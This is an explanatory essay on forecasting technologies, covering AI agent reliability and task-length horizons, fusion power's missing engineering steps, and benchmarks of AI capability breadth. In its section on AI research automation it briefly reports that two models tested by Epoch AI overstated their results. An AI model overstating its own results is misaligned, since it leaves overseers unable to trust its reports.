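The constant-hazard model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. A value of 1 means the hazard is constant, and a lower value means it falls. The value was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best AI models and 0.37 for people.

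This persuaded Ord, who wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate after all. The correction makes high reliability look further away. With a Weibull shape parameter of 0.6, the agent with the eight-hour horizon could complete tasks of only about 25 seconds at 99% reliability, instead of the seven minutes implied by a constant hazard rate.

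But METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits the results about as well as the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% horizon is 20 times longer. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the two apart where failures are very rare. METR (2026) compared about a dozen curves in March and found that several fit similarly well. It also found that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, which counts against any curve that makes success on short tasks almost certain.

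In METR (2026), one of the main researchers on the horizon paper wrote that nobody can measure 99% horizons without much larger and better tests. These would need around 300 varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty. The rule of three gives the same number, since it takes 300 successes in a row to show a failure rate below 1%. The whole METR suite had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

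There is also a dispute about what a falling hazard means. Suppose that agents have a 10% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance in each hour of a hard one, and that a test contains equal numbers of both. Agents fail 30% of all the tasks in the first hour, 24% of those remaining in the second and 19% of those remaining in the third. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant in every task, because agents fail more of the hard tasks early and most of the remaining tasks are easy. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

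Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves can't rule out a hazard that falls as the work goes on, and tested for one using repeated attempts at the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be exactly as hard as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If it falls, succeeding twice should be harder, because each attempt has to get through the riskier early part. Across tens of thousands of METR's runs, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. For five leading models in the older data, the results pointed to a rising hazard.

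The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. In the newer data, it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. It also depends on assumptions that can't be tested with these data, such as that difficulty varies in the same way among short tasks as among long ones. Settling the question would require experiments in which agents do the same task at several lengths.

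For someone who wants to know how often an agent will succeed on a varied set of tasks, the overall success rate matters more than its cause. For that purpose, the constant-hazard figure of 1/69 is probably too generous, since the measured 80% horizons were already shorter than the model predicts. The cause matters more to someone trying to improve the agent. Splitting the work into shorter pieces and checking each one may help if mistakes build up during a task, but it may not help at all if some tasks are too hard for the agent.

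### How reliable is reliable enough?

Not every job requires five nines. The more a failure costs, the more reliable a system has to be, and the more evidence it takes to show that it is. Suppose an agent saves $50 of labour each time it does a task. If a failure costs $100, because the user spots it at once and does the work by hand, the agent breaks even when it fails half the time. If a failure costs $50,000, the agent has to fail less than once in 1,000 tasks to be worth using, and by the rule of three, showing that would take 3,000 tasks without a failure.

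Karpathy draws this distinction within programming. In "vibe coding", where people let an AI write a program for fun or as a prototype and barely look at the code, a bug means trying again. In software that the public depends on, a mistake can leak the personal data of hundreds of millions of people. A model with the same error rate in both settings can therefore be good enough for the prototype but unacceptable for the public system. According to METR's January article, some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate above 98%, because failures are serious or hard to detect.

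Users tolerate errors most easily when they can see and undo them. A bad first draft or a poor film recommendation does little harm, and a robotaxi passenger may put up with a stop round the corner from the right address. Nobody can undo a crash, and a patient may not learn of a missed diagnosis until it is too late to treat the disease.

Human checking can make an unreliable system usable, but the checking doesn't always improve as the system does. METR warns that an agent that needs half as many interventions may need more work for each one, because the remaining failures are more complicated. IIHS says that drivers supervising cars that steer themselves tire and begin to trust the system too much, because watching a machine that is nearly always right is monotonous.

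## Listing the parts still missing: fusion energy

Counting failures works only for a system in regular use, and fusion has produced record-breaking experiments but no power plant. For a technology at this stage, the fifth step is to list every condition for turning the demonstration into a product and check which ones anyone has met.

A useful list starts with the customer and works backwards. A utility will buy fusion electricity if the price is acceptable. To offer that price, the plant has to run for most of the year. To have anything to sell, it has to make more electricity than it uses, and so on down to the fuel. Each condition is *shown* if someone has met it at about the scale a plant needs, *partly shown* if only at a smaller scale, for a shorter time or in isolation, and *untried* otherwise. The list should end with "all of these in one machine", because parts that work separately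 may not work together.

### Density, temperature and time

Fuel hot enough to fuse is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei. When deuterium and tritium fuse, the neutron flies out with 80% of the energy. The helium nucleus has the other 20% and, if it stays in the plasma, heats it. Meanwhile the plasma loses heat to its surroundings. Whether the heating keeps up depends on three quantities:

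- the density n, meaning the number of nuclei in each cubic metre
- the temperature T
- the energy confinement time τ, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it

The confinement time measures how quickly the plasma loses its heat, not how long the plasma lasts. A plasma that loses its heat within a second can last for many minutes if something keeps heating it, just as a leaky bucket stays full while the tap runs.

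Nuclei collide more often in dense fuel, so the heating in each cubic metre grows with the square of the density. It equals (n²/4) × R × E, where R measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature and E is the energy of one helium nucleus. The plasma holds 3nT of heat and loses it at a rate of 3nT/τ. If we ignore what it radiates as X-rays, the two balance when

n × τ = 12T / (R × E)

This is the Lawson criterion for ignition, the point at which the plasma keeps itself hot. It is named after John Lawson, who derived the first such rule in 1957. Physicists often multiply both sides by T to get the "triple product" n × T × τ, a single number for comparing machines.

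A plasma twice as dense needs only half the confinement time. *Overview of the Helios Design* (2025) describes a magnetic-confinement power plant with a confinement time of 1.8 seconds. At the National Ignition Facility (NIF), the fuel is far denser, and the whole reaction takes less than a billionth of a second.

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) warns readers of triple-product claims that temperature can't be traded in this way. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, reached a triple product high enough for a magnetic machine to break even if its fuel were at about 230 million degrees. But MagLIF's fuel was at only 30 million degrees, where nuclei fuse far less readily, so it was nowhere near breaking even.

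### Three kinds of gain

People use "gain" to mean at least three things. Fusion gain, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. For a laser machine, physicists usually divide by the energy of the laser light that reaches the target. Plant-level gain is the electricity a plant produces divided by the electricity it consumes, so it also includes losses in the lasers and turbines.

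The third kind is economic. *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* (Whyte, Lo and colleagues, 2026) defines economic gain as a plant's income divided by its costs. A plant with a gain below 1 has no prospect of a profit. Even a gain of 1 may not be enough, because the paper's model leaves out some costs.

NIF's results show how far apart the first two can be. After the December 2022 ignition shot, a laboratory official said that firing the laser had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, according to Rev's *Nuclear Fusion Breakthrough Panel Discussion Transcript* (2022). TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) gives a figure of 422 megajoules. The table uses both figures and treats the April 2025 record shot as having drawn as much as the 2022 shot. NIF has no turbine, so the last two rows are calculated for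 a hypothetical one that turns 40% of the heat into electricity, the efficiency in the Helios design.

| | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy released | 3.15 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 MJ | 2.08 MJ |
| Fusion gain | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| Electricity drawn by the laser | 300 to 422 MJ | 300 to 422 MJ |
| Fusion energy as a share of that electricity | 0.7% to 1.0% | 2.0% to 2.9% |
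| Electricity from an imaginary turbine | 1.3 MJ | 3.4 MJ |
| Imaginary plant-level gain | 0.003 to 0.004 | 0.008 to 0.011 |

So even the best shot would have returned only about 1% of the electricity the laser used. The laboratory built NIF mainly for nuclear weapons research and wanted a powerful laser rather than an efficient one, so the low return doesn't mean NIF failed.

A plant would need a more efficient laser and a higher fusion gain. If the laser turned 10% of its electricity into light and the turbine turned 40% of the heat into electricity, the plant would break even at a fusion gain of 25. To sell four-fifths of its electricity, it would need a gain of 125. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory plans to raise NIF's laser energy to 2.6 megajoules, which could make yields above 30 megajoules possible, a gain of about 12.

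Magnetic machines need a lower fusion gain because their heating systems waste less electricity. If half of the electricity reaches the plasma as heat, then at a gain of 10 each megajoule of electricity would yield 5 megajoules of fusion energy. The plant could convert that into about 2 megajoules of electricity, some of which it would use to cool its magnets and run its pumps. With the 10%-efficient laser, the same gain would return only 0.4 megajoules of electricity.

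Reports often blur these meanings. Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* describes SPARC, a machine under construction in Massachusetts, as designed to produce more energy than it consumes. Commonwealth's own target is a fusion gain above 1, which is much easier to reach. Helion, a company in Washington state, used to promise "net electricity" from its Polaris prototype and now promises "electricity from fusion", according to Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. Polaris could meet the new goal with a plant-level gain far below 1.

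### Different machines hold different records

NIF has the highest fusion gain, but JET, a European machine in England, has released the most fusion energy in a single experiment. It released 69 megajoules in 2023, eight times NIF's best. JET was a tokamak, which uses magnets to hold plasma in a ring-shaped chamber. Its fusion gain in the 2023 experiment was only 0.37. The researchers were preparing for longer pulses on a bigger machine and weren't trying for a high gain. JET reached its highest gain in 1997.

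A third machine, TFTR in the United States, holds the triple-product record for tokamaks, set in 1996 with fuel at more than 460 million degrees. Wurzel and Hsu point out that JET achieved a higher gain with a lower triple product, because TFTR's fuel was hotter than the range in which a higher triple product reliably increases gain.

The best-known result for plasma duration comes from China's EAST tokamak. In January 2025 it held a plasma at 100 million degrees for 1,066 seconds (nearly 18 minutes), a world record at the time, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use*. EAST doesn't run on tritium, so it released very little fusion energy.

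No machine has come close to combining a gain of 4, an output of 69 megajoules and a run of 18 minutes, so these headline results don't show that fusion is nearly finished.

### What a power plant still needs

The table marks the conditions for a plant that burns deuterium and tritium.

| Condition | Mark in late 2026 | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion gain above 1 | Shown with lasers, partly shown with magnets | NIF's gain of 4.1; JET's gains below 1 |
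| Sustained operation or rapid repetition | Partly shown | 18 minutes without tritium; a few laser shots a day |
| Breeding tritium | Partly shown | Laboratory tests |
| Materials that survive the neutrons | Untried at a plant's dose | Design estimates |
| Heat exhaust | Partly shown | Exhaust systems in today's tokamaks |
| Maintenance and availability | Untried | Models |
| Plant-level gain above 1 | Untried | None |
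| A price that customers accept | Untried | Cost estimates |
| All of these in one machine | Untried | None |

### Keeping it running

Wurzel and Hsu count eight shots at the National Ignition Facility with a fusion gain above 1 between December 2022 and April 2025. A laser fusion plant firing ten times a second would fire eight shots in under a second.

A power plant's shots would also have to be consistent. NIF's record shot repeated a design that had released 5 megajoules the first time, and the laboratory credits the improvement to a better target and better laser delivery. The fuel capsules are diamond shells a hundred times smoother than a mirror, and a flaw smaller than a bacterium can affect the result. A plant would use a million capsules a day, so it couldn't pick out the best one for each shot, as researchers can for an important experiment.

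The capsules are still improving, though. The record design spreads a little tungsten gradually through the shell instead of putting it in a sharp layer. This raised the yield to as much as 2.2 times that of the closest earlier shot, according to the Russian article *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026).

Magnetic machines have made more progress toward sustained operation, but mostly at low fusion power. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international project ITER, expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, in bursts of perhaps 20 seconds at most. He told the Financial Times that nobody could sell electricity from such a source. Part of the difficulty is that tokamaks usually drive a current through the plasma in pulses. Stellarators instead twist the magnetic field with specially shaped coils outside the plasma,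 which makes them better suited to continuous operation but harder to design.

### Making tritium

Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, so hardly any exists in nature. A plant with the fusion power of Helios, 958 megawatts, would burn nearly 150 grams a day at full power, or more than 50 kilograms a year. No existing source could supply a fleet of such plants.

Engineers plan for each plant to make its own tritium. They would surround the plasma with a "blanket" containing lithium, which splits into tritium and helium when a neutron hits it. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, so if any neutrons escape or are absorbed by the steel, the plant makes less tritium than it uses. Designers therefore add a material such as lead or beryllium, in which one fast neutron can knock out another.

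The margin for breeding tritium is small, and a plant that fell 5% short would need more than 2.5 kilograms a year from elsewhere. According to TechSpot, researchers have bred tritium only in laboratory conditions. They still have to show that a full blanket can breed enough, and that the plant can extract the tritium and return it to the plasma without losing much.

### Surviving the neutrons and the heat

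The neutrons that carry the energy also damage the wall. They knock atoms out of place and turn some into other elements. They also produce helium, which doesn't dissolve in solid metal and builds up inside it.

The Helios designers chose a vanadium alloy for the inner wall and expect it to last 15 years. No fusion machine has run at high power for long enough to check such an estimate. Helios would release as much energy in about 0.07 seconds as JET did in its record experiment. Some companies hope to avoid the problem with a liquid wall. General Fusion, for example, proposes a wall of flowing lead and lithium that the plant could replace continuously.

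The helium nuclei's share of the energy heats the plasma and then has to leave through the plasma's edge. In Helios, that share would be about 190 megawatts. Some of it would leave as radiation, and the magnetic field would steer much of the rest to the divertor, a set of helium-cooled tungsten plates. Today's tokamaks have divertors, but none has handled a power plant's heat for months.

### Repairs and cost

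Even a wall that wears out as expected costs the plant money, because production stops during the replacement. Whyte and colleagues express this as

U = run time / (run time + replacement time)

where U is the share of the year in which the plant can produce power. The run time is the total fusion energy that each square metre of wall can take, divided by the fusion power that passes through it.

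Suppose, using invented numbers, that each square metre of wall can take 10 megawatt-years and that 4 megawatts pass through it. The wall then lasts two and a half years. If replacing it takes six months, U, the share of time the plant runs, is 83%. Doubling the power wears out the wall in 15 months and lowers U to 71%, so the plant sells only about 1.7 times as much electricity and has to replace its wall more often.

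Mohamed Abdou, an engineer at UCLA, warns that a failure inside the plasma chamber could shut the whole plant for months. Neutrons make the chamber radioactive, so people can't simply go in to repair it. Laser machines have maintenance problems too. Livermore is refurbishing all 192 of the one-ton optical units around NIF's target chamber after 20 years, even though NIF fired far less often than a power plant would.

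Time lost to repairs raises the price of electricity because investors expect a return whether the plant runs or not. Observer's *Nuclear Fusion Energy's Long Promised Future Starts to Look Commercially Real* (2026) reports cost estimates of up to $8,000 per kilowatt of capacity by 2050. An 8% annual return on $8,000 is $640 per kilowatt. At a U of 83%, that return adds about $88 to the price of each megawatt-hour. If replacing the wall took a year instead of six months, the addition would be $102. Neither figure includes the cost of staff or new walls.

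Whether customers would pay for fusion power depends on what else they can buy. In the modelling that Observer cites, fusion at about $7,000 per kilowatt could grow to 100 gigawatts, roughly the size of today's US nuclear fleet, if market conditions were favourable. If its competitors kept expanding quickly, fusion would have to cost less than half as much to grow that large.

### The projects in late 2026

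Commonwealth Fusion Systems had built about 80% of SPARC by July 2026, according to its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, who gave no new completion date. In August the company said SPARC would start operating "in coming months". *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*, on volny.centrum.cz, gives 2027 as the target for a fusion gain above 1. If SPARC succeeds, the first entry in the table will change to "shown" for magnets as well, but SPARC will not generate electricity.

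ARC, the 400-megawatt plant that the company plans in Virginia, is meant to do that. In July ARC was still going through permitting, although the company had applied for a grid connection and agreed to sell more than half of the output to Google and the energy company Eni. The company expects ARC to deliver power in the early 2030s. The plant would have to address nearly every remaining item on the list at once.

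ITER is a much larger tokamak in southern France that 34 countries support. The last section of its vacuum vessel arrived in October 2026 after 16 years of manufacturing, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. Workers had installed six of the nine modules that form the machine's core, the sixth almost half a year early. Even so, ITER is not scheduled to start operating with hydrogen and deuterium until 2034, reach full magnetic energy until 2036 or use tritium until 2039. ITER is an experiment and won't supply electricity either.

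China is building a tokamak called BEST in Hefei. Global Times reports that assembly is more than half complete. The plan is to finish construction by the end of 2027 and demonstrate electricity generation from deuterium-tritium fusion around 2030. Global Times doesn't report whether BEST is meant to produce more electricity than it uses, so a success could leave the plant-level entry unchanged.

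Helion has the earliest date for supplying electricity. In 2023 it agreed to supply Microsoft from 2028, and it is now building a plant called Orion to do so. Its machines squeeze pulses of plasma with magnets and recover electricity directly from the magnetic field, without a steam turbine. Neuhauser reports that Helion, on its website, now promises only "initial operations" in 2028. An executive has ruled out the full 50 megawatts that year and said the contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether that requires Orion to supply any electricity.

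### The companies and their critics

Commonwealth's case depends mainly on its magnets. The plasma pressure a magnetic field can hold rises with the square of the field's strength, and fusion power in a given volume rises roughly with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field therefore allows about 16 times the power in the same volume, so a small tokamak can produce as much power as a large one.

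*Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) reports that early reviewers of SPARC doubted only that CFS could build the magnets it needed. CFS tested a large prototype in 2021 and another type of magnet in 2024. By August 2026 it had tested 13 of the 18 production magnets of the main type that SPARC needs, and found them nearly identical. CFS identified the doubtful part early and tested it before building the rest, which is how progress on a missing part should look.

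The company also designed SPARC for a fusion gain above 10, so the machine could fall well short and still exceed 1. Operators can try the strongest field with a calmer plasma, or a weaker field with a plasma that holds its heat better. Shankland works for the company, but these specific engineering reasons make a fusion gain above 1 a reasonable expectation.

They are much weaker evidence about ARC. In June 2026 Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics. Peer reviewers can find mistakes in a prediction, but confirming it requires running a machine. Plasma calculations also can't establish how long a wall will last or how quickly a crew can replace it.

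The critics mostly focus on those later entries. TechSpot's article draws on a Financial Times report of September 2026. nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) reproduces the opening of that report, and Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”* gives a fuller account in Romanian. In the Romanian account, Bécoulet says connecting a fusion plant to the grid will "never happen" in the next five to ten years. Some insiders fear that exaggerated promises will cause trust to collapse.

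TechSpot's headline is misleading, because its article is mainly about materials, fuel and continuous operation, which are engineering problems. The article quotes Steven Cowley, director of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, who is confident that by the late 2030s a pilot plant could make more electricity than it uses. He expects early plants to need about ten years of testing and a commercial reactor to arrive around mid-century.

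This dispute is partly about words. Commonwealth calls ARC a commercial plant, while Cowley would probably call the first plant of its kind a pilot. They may be only about five years apart on when the first plant will produce more electricity than it uses. They disagree much more about how soon utilities could order such plants with confidence.

Cowley has the better argument on that question. Money can speed up construction, but to learn whether a wall lasts five years, engineers have to run it for five years or find a convincing way to speed up the damage. If it fails, they have to redesign it and test again. The same plant also has to breed its fuel, and every part on the list has to work, so the plant is less likely to be ready on time than any one part.

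The objections to Helion start with temperature, which is nearer the top of the list. Its prototype has reached 150 million degrees, but the company says it needs 250 to 300 million for commercial operation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?* Higher density or longer confinement can't make up for that shortfall.

Two physicists have also published papers that challenge the design. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner found that, contrary to Helion's assumption, the fuel nuclei probably wouldn't stay much hotter than the electrons around them. The company replies that it can recover electricity far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. Measuring the electricity that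 goes into and out of Polaris would do much to settle the dispute. Until Helion publishes that measurement, its 2028 date deserves much less confidence than SPARC's 2027 target.

### Missing parts and missing breadth

Waymo's cars can already do the whole job of driving in some settings, with human support, and now need to do it in more, whereas no fusion machine anywhere does everything a power plant must do. Physicists would learn a great deal about fuel capsules from a hundred more NIF shots, but nothing about whether a blanket can breed enough tritium.

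Driverless taxis and fusion would also spread differently after a first success. A good year for the taxis in Phoenix is weak evidence that they would work in Boston in January. Because plasma behaves the same way in Virginia as in Germany, most of the technical doubt about a second fusion plant would be gone once the first had run well for several years at an acceptable price. Local costs and regulations would still matter.

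Until then, fusion companies have to pay for the missing parts without income from a narrow deployment. Waymo can sell rides in fair weather while its engineers work on how the cars handle floods, but a fusion plant with a working magnet and an unreliable wall has very little electricity to sell.

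## Measuring how broad a capability is: AI models

Unlike a fusion plant, a system that may be useful for almost anything has no list of parts it still needs, so the sixth step is to measure how many kinds of task it does well. AI programs' success at board games didn't carry over to other work. Chess and Go have fixed rules, a full view of the board and an undisputed winner, so a program can look far ahead, or play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Few jobs have any of these features. Even DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by one method in 2017, needed a separately trained network for each game and couldn't use what it learned in one to play another.

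Language models are different because their developers train a single network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Text contains arithmetic, law, recipes and computer code, and a network that predicts all of it well has to learn some of each. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate a sentence or answer a quiz question after seeing a few examples in the user's request, without retraining. Nobody had built it specifically for those tasks, so researchers have to test such a model to find its limits, and they have four main ways to do that.

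### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI puzzles are based on Chollet's idea that intelligence is the efficient learning of new skills. Chollet (2026) introduced the newest set, ARC-AGI-3, in March. It consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The games avoid language and require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects and counting.

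ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public. For each level, its human baseline is the median number of moves among the people who finished. People could solve all the games, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. A common failure was to identify what a single move did but draw the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked.

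OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark depended on the software around it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, where it retains only the notes it writes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long sessions. With those features, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

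Scores rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, which is hard to reconcile with the view that models can only repeat what they have practised. The replays also show Astra inventing a compact notation for each game's rules as it played. The games used for these scores aren't public, but similar ones are, so developers could have trained on those. ARC Prize warns that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed goals and fully predictable rules, and it doesn't count the result as proof of general intelligence.

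Models did less well at a longer game. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that models struggled to learn from experience at a complex board game. The report predates Astra, so newer models may do better.

### One score from forty benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test that many models take. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than 40 of them, as Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark describes it, to give each model a single score. It rests on a simple curve:

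expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. It can then compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models connect the tests they did take.

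Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that, with growth speeding up in April 2024. By late 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top scores.

A single number can summarise so many tests because models that do well on one usually do well on the others. This pattern could reflect a general ability, which is how some psychologists interpret IQ, but scores would also rise together if developers worked on all the popular benchmarks at once. Similarly, pupils' marks in French and chemistry can rise together when a school hires better teachers for both, even though learning French doesn't teach pupils chemistry.

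The index also can't measure what its benchmarks leave out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave the two top models and four others real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Rating what each task demands

An average score gives the same forecast for every new task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) tries to do better by describing the tasks as well as the models. The method, known as ADeLe, works in four steps:

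1. Researchers write 18 rubrics, covering such things as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds.
2. An AI model, GPT-4o, reads each test question and rates from 0 to 5 how much it demands on each scale.
3. Researchers check how often the model under test succeeds at each level. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.
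4. A statistical program learns how demands relate to success, and predicts results on questions the model hasn't tried.

Suppose a model can handle tasks up to level 4 in logic but only up to level 2 in understanding other people's minds, and someone wants to use it for two new jobs. Drawing up a factory timetable demands level 3 in logic and no social understanding. Calming a quarrel between flatmates demands level 1 in logic and level 4 in understanding minds. The model's profile predicts that it will succeed at the timetable and fail at the quarrel, and anyone can check whether the prediction was right. If such predictions held up in fields far from the original tests, they would be good evidence that the scales describe real abilities.

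Microsoft Research, which took part in the work, reported in 2025 that the method predicted correctly about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both of which are now old models. That figure is hard to judge on its own, because always predicting success would be right 80% of the time for a model that succeeds on 80% of the questions.

*Scales++* (2025), which uses the same ratings to choose small but informative sets of test questions, lists most of the scales. They include spatial reasoning, but none covers handling objects or keeping a week-long project on track, so a model could have an excellent profile and still fail at either. The ratings also stop at 5, so once a model answers most level-5 questions correctly, its success rate never falls to half and its profile no longer shows where it would fail.

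### Task lengths in different fields

METR's task-length horizon can measure breadth if researchers compare it across fields. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

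METR ran out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest AI models precisely. In January it put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an error range from under 2 hours to over 20. The range for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

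METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons in software with those in other fields. Horizons were growing exponentially in most fields, but from very different levels. For operating a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, they were up to about 100 times shorter than for software. A hundredfold gap is between six and seven doublings, so screen work would reach any given horizon about two years after software if both doubled every 3.6 months, and nearly four years after if both doubled every seven months.

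Models are uneven even within software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The difficulty of those tasks therefore depends on something besides their length.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's original tasks are unrealistic. A program scores them, none involves interacting with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers.

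Figures from real work suggest that Witkin is right about agents' current level but goes too far about the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So the agents are improving quickly at real work too, but the tasks they complete half the time would take a person perhaps two or three hours, far short of a week.

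Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while a specialist who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. The same task can therefore count as ten hours at METR and one hour at OpenAI. Even after correcting for a tenfold difference, the benchmark estimates would still be three or four times too long.

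### Physics problems and famous conjectures

In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems at an average cost of under $3 each. Specialists in areas from fluid flow to black holes contributed the problems, and a typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the specialists found errors in their own solutions. The only problem it failed to solve, which no other model solved either, required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produces it.

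The range of problems matters as much as the score when measuring breadth. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems. Astra still solved 46 of them when it couldn't search the web, apparently because it had memorised much of the literature.

The problems were new but used existing methods. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions, as they might for a new graduate student. Chandra and colleagues ran each model only once, and one failure in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

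Another physics test gave lower scores. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the assumptions of published theories and asked five models what would follow. Without tools, the models fully solved between 19% and 74% of the 43 problems. *PHYRD* marks the argument as well as the result, which may explain some of the difference. Faulty marking can also make scores too low. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that when experts re-graded leading physics benchmarks, they found broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score.

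In mathematics, AI has gone beyond adapting known results. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in a finite time. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Their proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

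These proofs show how hard a problem the models can solve, but not how reliably they solve such problems. A mathematician can let a model try a thousand approaches because Lean rejects the ones that fail and only one has to succeed, but someone who needs the right answer every time can't work that way.

### Where the same models do badly

*DAYJOB*, by Surge AI, which sells data for training AI, tests models on tax work. The model has to go through a client's records, spot issues the client may have missed and produce work the client can rely on. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which missed only one physics problem in 50, passed 4.8%.

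A model must meet 95% of the marking criteria to pass, so the pass rate makes models look worse than their scores on individual criteria would. With 20 criteria, a model that met each one 82% of the time, independently, would pass about one attempt in ten. A client with a wrong tax return may not care that most of it was right, but a model that already meets most of the criteria could improve quickly. Surge AI also has a commercial interest in finding things that models can't yet do.

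Models have also struggled to invent methods in AI research. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are little evidence that they can invent one.

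METR found something similar with slightly older models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how agents tried to speed up a training program that volunteers had already cut from 45 minutes to under two minutes. With up to $10,000 to spend on each run, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The project's maintainer considered about 70% of the AI ideas usable, though many weren't very original.

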